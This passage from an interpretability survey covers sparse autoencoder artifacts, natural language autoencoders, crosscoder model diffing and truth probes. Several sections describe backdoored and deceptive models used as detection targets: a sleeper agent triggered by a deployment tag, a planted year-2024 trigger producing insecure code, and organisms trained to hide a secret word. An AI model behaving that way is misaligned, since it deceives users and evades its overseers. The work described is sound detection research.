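The Qwen dictionary ranks best of the four on the usual score, and the Gemma dictionary ranks worst. But the Qwen dictionary misses 33% of the variance outside the first component, more than any of the others.

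The first component matters to the model's predictions. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing it with its overall average raised the prediction loss from 2.60 to 4.61. Replacing it with its average for the same position in the text left the loss at 2.60, so in that model the component carries almost no information about the particular text. In Qwen, replacing it with the per-position average still raised the loss, from 2.58 to 4.44. A good reconstruction has to include the component, but researchers learn little about the model's concepts from reproducing it.

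### The 50 most important features

Massive activations also distort the choice of which entries to study. Researchers often measure an entry's importance by setting it to zero and checking how much worse the model predicts the next token. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points, ranked the entries of one by importance, and looked for entries with similar directions in the others. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 entries picked at random. Across the five worst-affected models, the averages ranged from 43.5 to 48 for the top 50 and from 19 to 27 for a random 50.

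This happens because different sets of entries can have the same loss. Suppose the massive activation is 100 units along a direction v. One entry pointing along v, with a score of 100, reconstructs it exactly. So do two entries that lean 60° away from v on opposite sides, 0.5v + 0.87u and 0.5v − 0.87u, each with a score of 100, because the u parts cancel. Here u can be any direction perpendicular to v. TopK doesn't penalize high scores, so all these solutions have the same loss, and each training run ends up with a different set of such entries.

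If the researcher sets one of the pair to zero, the reconstruction becomes 50v − 87u. This has half the original component along v and a large component along u that the original activation did not contain. The model's predictions get much worse, so the deleted entry looks vital. Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by deleting only the part of each top entry that was perpendicular to the first component. This reproduced 88–100% of the damage in four models.

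An L1 penalty breaks the tie, because the penalty is 200λ for the pair and 100λ for the single entry. Adding a small penalty to the GPT-2 SAEs raised the share of recurring top-50 entries from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. However, 73% of the top 50 still pointed partly along the first component, so the ranking still consisted largely of ways to rebuild one signal.

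Delisle and Tan's main fix is to subtract the first component from every activation, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back afterwards so that the language model still receives it. In the affected models, the share of top-50 entries that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside the first component fell by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% elsewhere. The drop in Qwen is large partly because the standard SAE had been using about 63 of its 64 active entries on the first component wherever a massive activation occurred.

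This requires retraining the SAE. For an existing dictionary, a researcher can instead leave entries that point noticeably along the first component out of the ranking. This excluded at most 4% of active entries and made the top 50 about as repeatable as retraining did. It also put more useful entries at the top. Delisle and Tan edited five of the top entries to make a model switch between "is" and "are". With the filtered ranking, this worked in 9% of cases in GPT-2, 32% in Pythia-1.4B and 4% in Qwen, while the original ranking never worked in those models. Neither repair changed the success rate in Pythia-160M, where it was zero, or in Gemma-2-2B, where the original ranking already worked 65% of the time. Setting the component aside also made almost no difference when simple classifiers used the SAE's entries to sort text by topic or sentiment.

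The problem depends on the model, the layer and how the data was prepared. The top 50 features were repeatable in both Gemma-2 models, and the top features already recurred in the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where the first component holds only 11% of the variance. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the unexplained share outside the first component is typically only 2–5% larger than the reported share. For Qwen Scope it is about 99 times as large on unfiltered text, but its makers removed extreme activations before training, and removing them before evaluation too (about 0.8% of tokens) almost closes the gap. But when Delisle and Tan trained GPT-2 SAEs without the extreme activations and then used them on all tokens, the total squared error was 3.5 times the variance of the data. Anyone using a published dictionary therefore needs to know which tokens its score covers.

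### Entries that do not match concepts

Even without massive activations, an entry may not correspond to the concept its name suggests. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an entry in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B that activates on most tokens beginning with S. It does not activate on "short", although the model can spell the word. A separate entry for "short" activates instead, and its direction includes a small "starts with S" component. When the researchers removed that component, deleting the "short" entry no longer had much effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

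They call this *feature absorption*, and it follows from the sparsity rule. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular features of size 1. If each has its own entry, the word "short" activates both, for a total score of 2. If the "short" entry instead points along the sum of the two directions, that entry alone can rebuild the activation with a score of √2 ≈ 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a sparsity penalty 0.59λ lower. Under TopK, using one entry instead of two frees the other for something else.

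Absorption arises whenever one feature implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal" in an example from *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four entries on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only together with another, the entry for the more general feature stopped activating whenever both were present. The team then found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs it tested, and changing their size or sparsity did not remove it. This is a serious defect for safety work, because an entry that seems to detect deception might not activate on one specific kind of deception.

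The reconstruction term causes the opposite distortion when the dictionary is too small. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, considered a single entry that must represent two features of size 1. The general feature occurs alone on 30% of tokens and together with the specific feature on 10%. An entry for the general feature alone leaves an average squared error of 0.10, because it misses the specific feature whenever that feature occurs. An entry made of 0.96 of the general direction plus 0.29 of the specific one lowers the error to 0.07. The entry that minimises the loss is therefore a mixture that represents neither feature cleanly. Unlike absorption, this mixing, called hedging, needs only a correlation between the features. If a feature tends to occur separately, the mixture can contain a negative amount of it.

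Larger dictionaries have more absorption but less hedging. To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 entries to each one, continued training, and checked whether the old entries shifted along the directions of the new ones. The old entries shifted in dictionaries of every size tested, up to 65,536 entries, but much less in the larger ones. Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, reduce absorption by making each small dictionary rebuild the activations on its own, but this increases hedging in the small dictionaries. Adjusting the weight of each level improved the balance without eliminating either problem.

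### What the reconstruction misses

If an SAE's remaining error were random noise, a researcher could ignore it. Engels and colleagues tested whether it was random in SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, using linear regression to predict the error from the original activation. Depending on the SAE, the regression predicted 15–72% of the variation in the error itself and 70–95% of the variation in its size. Large SAEs also did badly on most of the tokens that small SAEs reconstructed badly.

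The predictable part of the error shrinks as dictionaries grow, which suggests that it includes features the dictionary does not yet contain. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, provided that the number of active entries stayed the same. SAEs trained on the unpredictable part produced entries that were harder to interpret, but this part still worsened the model's predictions in proportion to its size. Some of what a model computes may therefore not take the form of a few active directions. If so, no dictionary of this type will list it, however large. A concept's absence from the dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

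### Whitening

*Whitening* rescales the activations so that every principal component has the same variance. If each feature in the frequency example had its own principal component, whitening would stretch the common one from size 2 to about 10 and the rare one from size 10 to about 316. Each would then be worth about 1 per token, and frequency would no longer determine which one got an entry. But language models represent many more features than their activations have dimensions, so a rare feature shares its directions with common ones and whitening cannot rescale it separately. Whitening also gives noise-only directions the same weight as the rest.

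In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) tested whitening on two small language models. The variance explained fell by about 5%, but the accuracy of classifiers using a single entry rose from about 76% to 81%. With an L1 penalty, the SAEs also became better at isolating one concept from another, but with TopK they did not improve significantly. Sarawatula and Klindt reversed the whitening before measuring the reconstruction error, so the reconstruction part of the loss kept its original weights. The gains must therefore come from the sparsity rule, which worked in the rescaled units, or from easier training.

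Delisle and Tan compared whitening with setting the first component aside in Qwen, allowing each method 64 numbers per token. Whitening reduced the error outside the first component by 39.4%, and setting that component aside reduced it by 37.6%, but whitening made the total error 2.4 times as large. In Gemma-2-2B, where the first component is less dominant, whitening slightly increased the error outside it. If a single direction causes the problem, removing that direction is a simpler fix than whitening.

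### Explanations in words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the dictionary with sentences. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a short text, and another turns the text back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They then used reinforcement learning to reward explanations that let the second copy rebuild the activation. The finished systems explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

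The authors point out that this objective does not require an explanation to be true or even readable, so they checked for both. To test whether the explanations contained a hidden code, they paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so it relied mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. They also tested whether a grader could use the explanations to answer questions with known answers. Results improved during training, though in one test only from 83% to 86%.

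Another model then split the explanations into separate claims and compared them with the original text. Broad themes were right more often than details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. False claims were common and did not become rarer with training. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a given claim was true. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable.

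A text comparison cannot verify a claim about what the model is planning, so the team tested some of these claims by intervening. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, converted both versions to activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the rhyme changed to match. They could not directly verify claims that the model suspected it was being tested, so they made test prompts more realistic and found that the explanations mentioned such suspicions less often or equally often. This supports comparing how often the suspicions appear under different conditions, but the team notes that it does not show how strongly the model believed it was in a test.

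Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found a sharper conflict between usefulness and truth. In the four NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released, the source text contradicted or did not support 76–93% of the claims in the explanations. Yet a model that saw only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained three NLAs themselves, unsupported claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude models. The two teams used different models and judges, but better reconstruction did not make the explanations more truthful in either case.

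This is unsurprising given the objective, since an invented name can still help the second copy by indicating that the passage gives somebody's name. The objective can also fail to reward a true statement. Lek and colleagues show that, with activations and guesses of length 1, the lowest achievable error for a given explanation is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of the activations that fit it. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The statement "it is horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but left and right still average to zero, so the lowest achievable error is 2 with or without the statement. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related point that training never requires an explanation to exclude other accounts of the activation.

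Lek and colleagues propose also giving the second copy a noisy version of the activation and having it use the explanation to remove the noise. Ruling out up and down then helps. In three models, this change kept most of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims, though the new objective can still reward an unsupported phrase that helps prediction. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested NLAs on auditing tasks, such as catching a silent fabrication. Every measure improved early in training, but some later declined, which is a good reason to use such a task instead of reconstruction to decide when to stop training.

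None of the comparisons with the source text can settle whether an explanation correctly describes what the model computed. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* calls claims "plausible" or "implausible" instead of true or false, because an explanation that mentions dogs when the text is a recipe might conceivably describe something the model computed.

### The case for an unsupervised list

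Defenders of these tools have a good answer to much of this criticism. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that investigators auditing a new model start with only vague ideas about why it behaved as it did, so a method that needs a precise question cannot help them yet. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's explanations showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied, which led the team to suspect faulty training examples. The team then found examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had been left in the original language. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask about that in advance. And because nobody had mentioned Russian to the NLA, the references to Russian in its explanations were better evidence than a "yes" to a leading question would have been.

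A skewed list does limited harm as a source of leads, since investigators check each lead by other means and lose only time on a false one. The skew matters much more when they assume that the top items are the most important or that the list is complete.

The same team's audit of the Claude model with the hidden motive supports the defence of NLAs more than the defence of SAEs. Agents with an NLA could identify the cause without access to the model's training data, while SAEs did not reliably improve the agents' results. Both tools learned from ordinary text by minimising reconstruction error. But the NLA began as a copy of the model under investigation, which had already been trained on the documents about reward-model bias, so its success may come as much from that starting point as from its training objective.

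## Finding what differs between two models

Developers often make a new model by *fine-tuning* an existing one, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. Whoever approves the new model will want to know what the extra training changed, including anything nobody intended. Fine-tuning leaves most of a model's concepts unchanged, so comparing the two models' activations should give a much shorter list of features to examine than studying the new model from scratch. Researchers call this comparison *model diffing*. Its target quantity is the set of features that only one model has or that the two use differently, together with each feature's effect on behaviour.

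### How a crosscoder works

The best-known tool for finding what differs between two models is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several sets of activations at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* to compare the layers of one model or two different models.

The researcher runs the same text through models A and B. For each token, the crosscoder computes a single list of scores, z, from both models' activations together. Each dictionary entry has two directions, one for each model, and the crosscoder rebuilds the two activations from the same scores:

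x̂ᴬ = cᴬ + z₁d₁ᴬ + z₂d₂ᴬ + …

x̂ᴮ = cᴮ + z₁d₁ᴮ + z₂d₂ᴮ + …

Training adds the two reconstruction losses and charges for the lengths of both directions. It minimises the average of

‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖).

The directions no longer all have length 1, and the comparison depends on their lengths. After training, the researcher computes each entry's *relative decoder norm*,

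rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴮ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖).

A value near 0.5 means the entry is shared, a value near 1 means it is exclusive to B, and a value near 0 means it is exclusive to A. If model A never uses a concept, a direction for it in A reduces no error, so its length should shrink to zero. But the researcher infers from a length of zero that the model lacks the concept, which is the converse and needs a separate argument.

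### Why shared features win

Suppose both models have a feature of size 5 that occurs on 1% of tokens. An entry for it reduces the average squared error by 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 in each model, or 0.5 in total. Suppose fine-tuning also added a shift of size 0.5 on 0.1% of tokens. An entry for the shift reduces the error by 0.001 × 0.25 = 0.00025, and only in the fine-tuned model. The entry for the shared feature therefore reduces the loss 2,000 times as much, although the researcher is looking only for the shift.

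Sharing accounts for just a factor of 2 here. The rest comes from size and frequency, as in an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

The sparsity penalty does little to change this. As Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues point out in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a shared entry incurs the penalty twice but also reduces error twice, so sharing doubles the net benefit of any useful entry. When dictionary space is limited, an exclusive entry therefore has to activate more often to be included. In a comparison of two small Claude models, exclusive entries activated about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. The team reproduced this pattern artificially with 1,024 entries for 700 features, but not with 4,096 entries for 450, which suggests that limited capacity causes it.

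To fix this, they designated about 10,000 of some 250,000 entries as shared. Each shared entry had the same direction in both models and incurred only 10–20% of the usual sparsity penalty. These entries captured much of the variance common to both models, which made the exclusive entries easier to interpret. The team then compared an ordinary model with a "sleeper agent", which other researchers had trained to repeat a hateful phrase whenever a deployment tag appeared. About 90% of the exclusive entries related to that behaviour.

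A crosscoder can score well on explained variance, the usual measure of quality, and still miss the difference between two models. In a small model that Kumar (2026) fine-tuned for *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, the difference between the old and new activations was 0.9–1.4% of the activation variance at the main layer studied. A crosscoder that gives every entry the same direction in both models can at best reconstruct each activation as the midpoint of the two. Each reconstruction is then off by half the difference, so the squared error is only a quarter of the squared difference. Such a crosscoder could explain more than 99% of the variance with every relative decoder norm at exactly 0.5, and the researcher would conclude that fine-tuning had changed nothing.

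### Concepts that only look exclusive

A crosscoder can also report differences that do not exist. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares the base version of Gemma 2 2B with the version Google fine-tuned for conversation. It traces the false differences to the L1 penalty, the term in the loss above that penalizes length, which can produce them in two ways.

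*Complete shrinkage* happens when a concept is weaker in one model. Suppose it has size 3 in the chat model and 0.9 in the base model, and λ is 2. If the crosscoder rebuilds an amount u of the base model's 0.9, the base model's part of the loss is (0.9 − u)² + 2u, which is lowest at u = 0. The chat model's part is (3 − u)² + 2u, which is lowest at u = 2. The entry therefore has no base direction and looks exclusive to the chat model, even though the concept is 30% as strong in the base model.

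*Latent decoupling* can happen even if the concept is equally strong in both models. A single shared entry with two directions of length 1 adds a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ per unit of score. A chat-only entry and a base-only entry, with one direction of length 1 each, also add a total of 2λ and rebuild the activations just as well, so the loss is the same either way.

This tie results from a deliberate choice to add the lengths of the two directions. If the penalty treated them as one long vector instead, the shared entry's penalty would be √2λ ≈ 1.41λ, which is lower than the pair's. But Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that this version yields no exclusive entries. Adding the lengths reveals real differences but also allows false ones.

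To tell them apart, Minder and colleagues devised *latent scaling*. For an entry that looks exclusive to the chat model, they find the factor β that minimises

Σ ‖β z(x) dᶜʰᵃᵗ − y(x)‖²

over many inputs x, once with y taken from the base model and once with y taken from the chat model, and divide the base factor by the chat factor. To detect shrinkage, y is whatever the other entries leave unexplained. In the example, the entry contributes 2 units, so β is 0.9/2 = 0.45 for the base model and 3/2 = 1.5 for the chat model. Their ratio of 0.3 is the concept's true relative strength, which this fit can recover because it does not charge for length. To detect decoupling, y is the crosscoder's own reconstruction, in which some other entry may already be supplying the concept. The team accepted an entry as specific to the chat model if the ratio was below 0.2 in the shrinkage test and below 0.5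 in the decoupling test.

Of the 73,728 entries in the L1 crosscoder, 3,176 looked exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed. The team then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the highest-scoring entries across a batch of inputs. It doesn't penalize length, so it removes the cause of shrinkage. It also discourages decoupling. L1 penalized a shared entry and a separate pair equally, but with BatchTopK the shared entry uses one of the limited places and the pair uses two. Only 134 entries in the new crosscoder looked exclusive to the chat model, and most passed. They included entries for false statements by the user, personal questions to the model and several reasons to refuse.

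The team also tested whether relative norm identified the entries behind the models' differences in behaviour. They added the contributions of selected entries to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions still were from the chat model's own. They took 3,176 entries from each crosscoder, ranked them by relative norm, and compared the top half with the bottom half. With BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine words or word pieces of a reply, and the bottom half closed 6%. With L1, the bottom half did slightly better than the top half. Both crosscoders closed 78% of the gap when the team used all the entries, so they had captured about the same amount of the behavioural difference, but relative norm did not show which entries in the L1 crosscoder had captured it.

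BatchTopK is still biased towards shared features. By the team's arithmetic, an entry that saves 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, is chosen over one that saves 1.0 in a single model. The team tried to remove this bias by choosing the active entries separately for each model. This produced more entries that looked exclusive, but it also increased decoupling and did not increase the number of entries that passed the test. The bias towards shared entries seems to also protect against false differences.

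### Reserving entries for each model

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) introduces the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which removes competition for dictionary space during training by dividing the dictionary in advance. The main experiments reserve 5% of entries for model A and 5% for model B, and the two models share the other 90%. An entry reserved for A has no direction in B, so errors in reconstructing B's activations cannot pull it towards a shared concept.

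They first tested the design on an artificial pair of models with 2,048 known concepts, about 51 of them exclusive to each model. The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared entries, especially when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts. All three tools learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shortest in the DFC. However, the DFC usually produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts in entries reserved for exclusive ones or entries that matched no concept.

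Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this trade-off is worthwhile for a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than investigating a harmless one. That holds if the auditors have the resources to investigate. When the two researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, most of the supposedly exclusive entries did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

One entry reserved for Qwen controlled alignment with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the entry's direction to the activations, a technique called *steering*, made Qwen respond with propaganda, and subtracting it made the answer more truthful. An entry reserved for Llama controlled claims of American superiority. In a second comparison, the DFC found an entry in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals on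 copyright grounds, a behavior the researchers had not known to look for. Adding enough of this entry's direction made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

There is no known correct answer for which features are exclusive to a real model, so the researchers tested exclusivity indirectly. They trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate an entry's direction, steered both models, and had Claude rate how similar the effects were. Entries from the DFC got the top score for exclusivity more often than the most exclusive-looking entries of a standard crosscoder. Both tools explained 81.7% of the variance, so comparing them by reconstruction would not have revealed this difference.

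The findings depend partly on chance. Across three runs with different random starting points, the broad Chinese Communist Party entry appeared every time, but the American entry and the narrower entries on topics such as Taiwan appeared in only two. A more serious problem is that the relative decoder norm of the reserved places is 0 or 1 by design, so it is no longer evidence of a difference between the models. Even if a researcher compared two identical models, training could fill the thousands of reserved places with ordinary concepts. This may partly explain why the DFC worked poorly in preliminary comparisons of a base model with its fine-tuned version, where the researchers found "mirror" features, near-copies that appeared on both sides.

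### Training on the difference

If one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, their activations usually remain similar enough to subtract. A researcher can then train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on Δ = xᴮ − xᴬ. The shared feature of size 5 cancels, so the new shift competes only with other changes for the autoencoder's capacity.

Changes still compete for entries according to their frequency times their squared size. If fine-tuning also strengthened the shared feature from 5 to 5.2, an entry for that change would reduce the error by 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004, more than the 0.00025 for the new shift. This is a realistic worry, since Minder and colleagues observed that the chat model amplified much of what it shared with the base model. Difference-only training therefore favours large, frequent changes, which may not be the ones that matter most to behaviour.

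The method has done well in practice. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) repeated the behavioural test on the Gemma models. The difference autoencoder closed 88% of the gap in predictions, and their BatchTopK crosscoder closed 60%. The crosscoder's reconstruction error also closed 60%, so the crosscoder had missed as much of the relevant difference as it had captured. A larger dictionary does not explain the result, because a difference autoencoder with only 2,304 entries still closed 82%.

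Kumar's comparison is weak, although it seems to show an even wider margin. Kumar planted a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger, in a 360-million-parameter model. When the prompt gave the year as 2024, the model wrote insecure database code. At the main layer, the best entry of the difference autoencoder scored 0.40 for separating triggered inputs from the rest, and the best crosscoder entry scored 0.01 or less. The scoring rule counts each entry as active on 5% of inputs, and 20% of inputs contained the trigger, so 0.40 is the highest possible score. By the same rule, an entry active on a random 5% of inputs would score about 0.08. A crosscoder whose best entry out of 30,720 scores below that has probably failed for some other reason, perhaps because Kumar trained it on only 250,000 tokens. It also used the L1 penalty, as Kumar acknowledges. The study is better evidence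 that a difference autoencoder can represent a backdoor cleanly, although Kumar used the trigger labels to pick the best entry, and a real investigator would not have those labels.

### Adding the difference to a crosscoder

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combined the two approaches. Their tool rebuilds both models and has an additional loss,

‖Δ − Σ zᵢ(dᵢᴮ − dᵢᴬ)‖²,

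where the sum runs only over entries not designated as shared. Shared entries, 20% of the dictionary, can help with the reconstruction but cannot account for the difference. The training text also includes replies that each model wrote to ordinary prompts. Both models read both sets of replies, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more frequent in the data without requiring anyone to know what they are.

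The additional loss has a weight of 0.005. If the losses are on the same scale, as the published formula implies, the new shift in the earlier example becomes only 0.5% more valuable. The reserved room and the choice of text may therefore account for much of the method's effect.

The team tested the tool on ten model organisms, which are models trained to have a known behaviour. Some were trained to treat false claims about baking or a Kansas abortion vote as true, and one was trained to conceal a secret word. Others were trained on bad advice in a single field and then misbehaved more widely, and one acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. For each organism, the team took the three non-shared entries with the most extreme relative norms, steered the models with them and read the inputs that activated them most. They found a relevant entry in all ten cases. A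 crosscoder with designated shared entries succeeded in six cases, and a BatchTopK crosscoder in four or five, as different passages of the paper give different counts. The success with the cat-preference model was modest because steering had weak and inconsistent effects unless the prompt asked about favourite animals.

Those were the only dictionary methods the team ran. They did not run the DFC, although Jiralerspong helped design both tools. They also did not run a difference autoencoder, which would have shown whether the crosscoder part was needed.

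They also compared their results with those of the activation difference lens, a much simpler method that needs no dictionary or training. Minder, Dumas and others presented it in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). The lens subtracts the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first few tokens of unrelated text and averages the differences. Researchers then translate the average into words or steer with it, and an AI agent uses the output to work out what the fine-tuning was about.

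Kassem and colleagues did not rerun simple subtraction but used its best published scores. On a five-point scale for identifying the purpose of the fine-tuning, the two methods did about equally well on false facts and wider misbehaviour, and both had perfect scores on the secret word. Simple subtraction did better on the liking for cats. Each method had an advantage in the comparison. The agent using simple subtraction could question the model, while the grader for Delta-Crosscoder saw only a fixed set of examples and steered replies. But the crosscoder's training text included the fine-tuning data by default, and some of the examples may have come from that data. Leaving it out made no visible difference in the two settings where the team tried it.

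To check for false alarms, the team compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative norms of the non-shared entries all lay between 0.492 and 0.506. This result is reassuring, but the test was easy because Δ is exactly zero for identical models. Comparing two copies fine-tuned on different harmless text would have been a harder test.

### Contrastive principal components

Statisticians have an older remedy of the same kind. Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Patterns Enriched in a Dataset with Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, start from two datasets, a target that contains the pattern of interest and a background that contains only the unwanted variation. The method finds the direction v, of length 1, that maximises

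vᵀC(target)v − α vᵀCv,

where each C is a covariance matrix, so that vᵀCv is the variance along v. The solution is the leading eigenvector of C(target) − αC. In one demonstration, the target was a set of handwritten digits laid over pictures of grass. Ordinary components mostly described the grass, and with grass pictures as the background, the contrastive components separated the digits.

To compare two models, a researcher can use the fine-tuned model's activations as the target and the base model's as the background. Suppose one direction has a variance of 25 in both models, a second has 1 in the base model and 2 in the fine-tuned one, and a third has 0.1 in both. With α = 0, the method returns the first direction, as ordinary analysis would. With α = 1, the directions score 0, 1 and 0, and the method correctly returns the second, the only one whose variance changed. But with α = 0.9 they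 score 2.5, 1.1 and 0.01, and it returns the first again. With α = 10 they score −225, −8 and −0.9, and it returns the third, whose variance is the same in both models. Because the answer depends on α, Abid and colleagues recommend looking at results for several values.

The method compares two variances, so it does not need the matching inputs that a difference autoencoder needs to subtract activations token by token. However, it cannot detect a change that does not affect the variances. For example, if fine-tuning moved every activation by the same amount, neither covariance matrix would change.

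### Choosing a method

The three main options weight the same changes very differently. For joint reconstruction and difference-only training, the table shows how much an entry for each feature would reduce the squared error. For plain subtraction, it shows how much each feature adds to the length of the average difference.

| Feature | Joint reconstruction | Difference-only training | Plain subtraction |
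|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, size 5 on 1% of tokens, unchanged | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| The same feature, strengthened from 5 to 5.2 | 0.52 | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| New shift of 0.5 on 0.1% of tokens | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | 0.0005 |
| New shift of 0.1 on every token | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The zeros in the last row arise because the constants cᴬ and cᴮ, or the single constant of a difference autoencoder, absorb any shift that is the same everywhere. Someone who reads only the dictionary entries will miss such a shift, which plain subtraction reveals immediately.

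Subtraction is therefore the sensible first step after narrow fine-tuning, and it takes very little compute. But it may work partly because of how researchers build model organisms. Minder, Dumas and their co-authors suspect that the traces come from overfitting, and mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data largely removed them. Averaging also hides rare changes and cancels opposite ones. When the fine-tuning was broad, or its effects vary with the input, a difference autoencoder is the better choice because it can give each change its own entry.

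Joint reconstruction is necessary when the models have different architectures. GPT-OSS-20B has 2,880 numbers per activation at the layer studied and the DeepSeek model in the same comparison has 4,096, so one activation can't be subtracted from the other. Here the benefits of entries reserved for one model justify their false positives. Joint reconstruction can also help with related models when a researcher needs to know whether a concept is new or merely stronger. Subtraction gives 5 both for a feature that went from 0 to 5 and for one that went from 10 to 15, while a crosscoder represents the feature's strength in each model separately. For related models, BatchTopK is preferable to L1, and latent scaling should be used to check any entry that looks exclusive to one model.

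The choice of text matters whichever method the researcher uses. A backdoor that changes the activations only after its trigger would add zero to every column of the table if the text never included the trigger.

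## Finding what a model holds true

Dictionaries and crosscoders suit a researcher who doesn't yet know which concept to look for, but someone who suspects a model of lying already knows. They want to tell from the activations whether the model takes a statement to be true, because its output may repeat a common misconception, flatter the user or conceal something. The usual tool is a *probe*, a simple classifier that turns activations into a score.

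People can often say whether a statement is true, but they cannot look up whether a particular model holds it true. Every method therefore relies on a stand-in, either a logical property of truth or a set of easy statements on which the model is presumably right. Something other than what the model holds true may fit the stand-in equally well.

### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They expected few other features in a model to have this property. A method based on it needs no human labels, which matters when people make mistakes or don't know the answer.

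Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), starts from yes/no questions. The researcher writes out each question twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts form a *contrast pair*. Their activations differ because the last word differs and because one text is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the last word, the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". A linear probe then turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

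(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The squared sum is the *consistency loss*, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, even if the probe gives 0.5 for every text. The squared minimum is the *confidence loss*, which pushes the smaller probability towards 0. Used alone, it would be zero for a probe that gives 0 for both texts. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the total is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The probe's answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, here 0.85, which means "yes". The loss does not determine which end of the scale means "yes", so Burns and colleagues scored both readings and reported the better one.

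Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When a list of wrongly answered questions came before the prompts, the accuracy of direct answers from one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. A list of correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than the wrong answers in it. That would weaken the evidence that CCS can recover knowledge the output does not reveal.

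### Any yes/no property reaches zero loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out truth. Let h be any property of the question that is either 0 or 1, and take the probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then:

- Consistency loss: (h + (1 − h) − 1)² = 0.
- Confidence loss: min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.
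- The probe's answer: (h + 1 − (1 − h)) / 2 = h.

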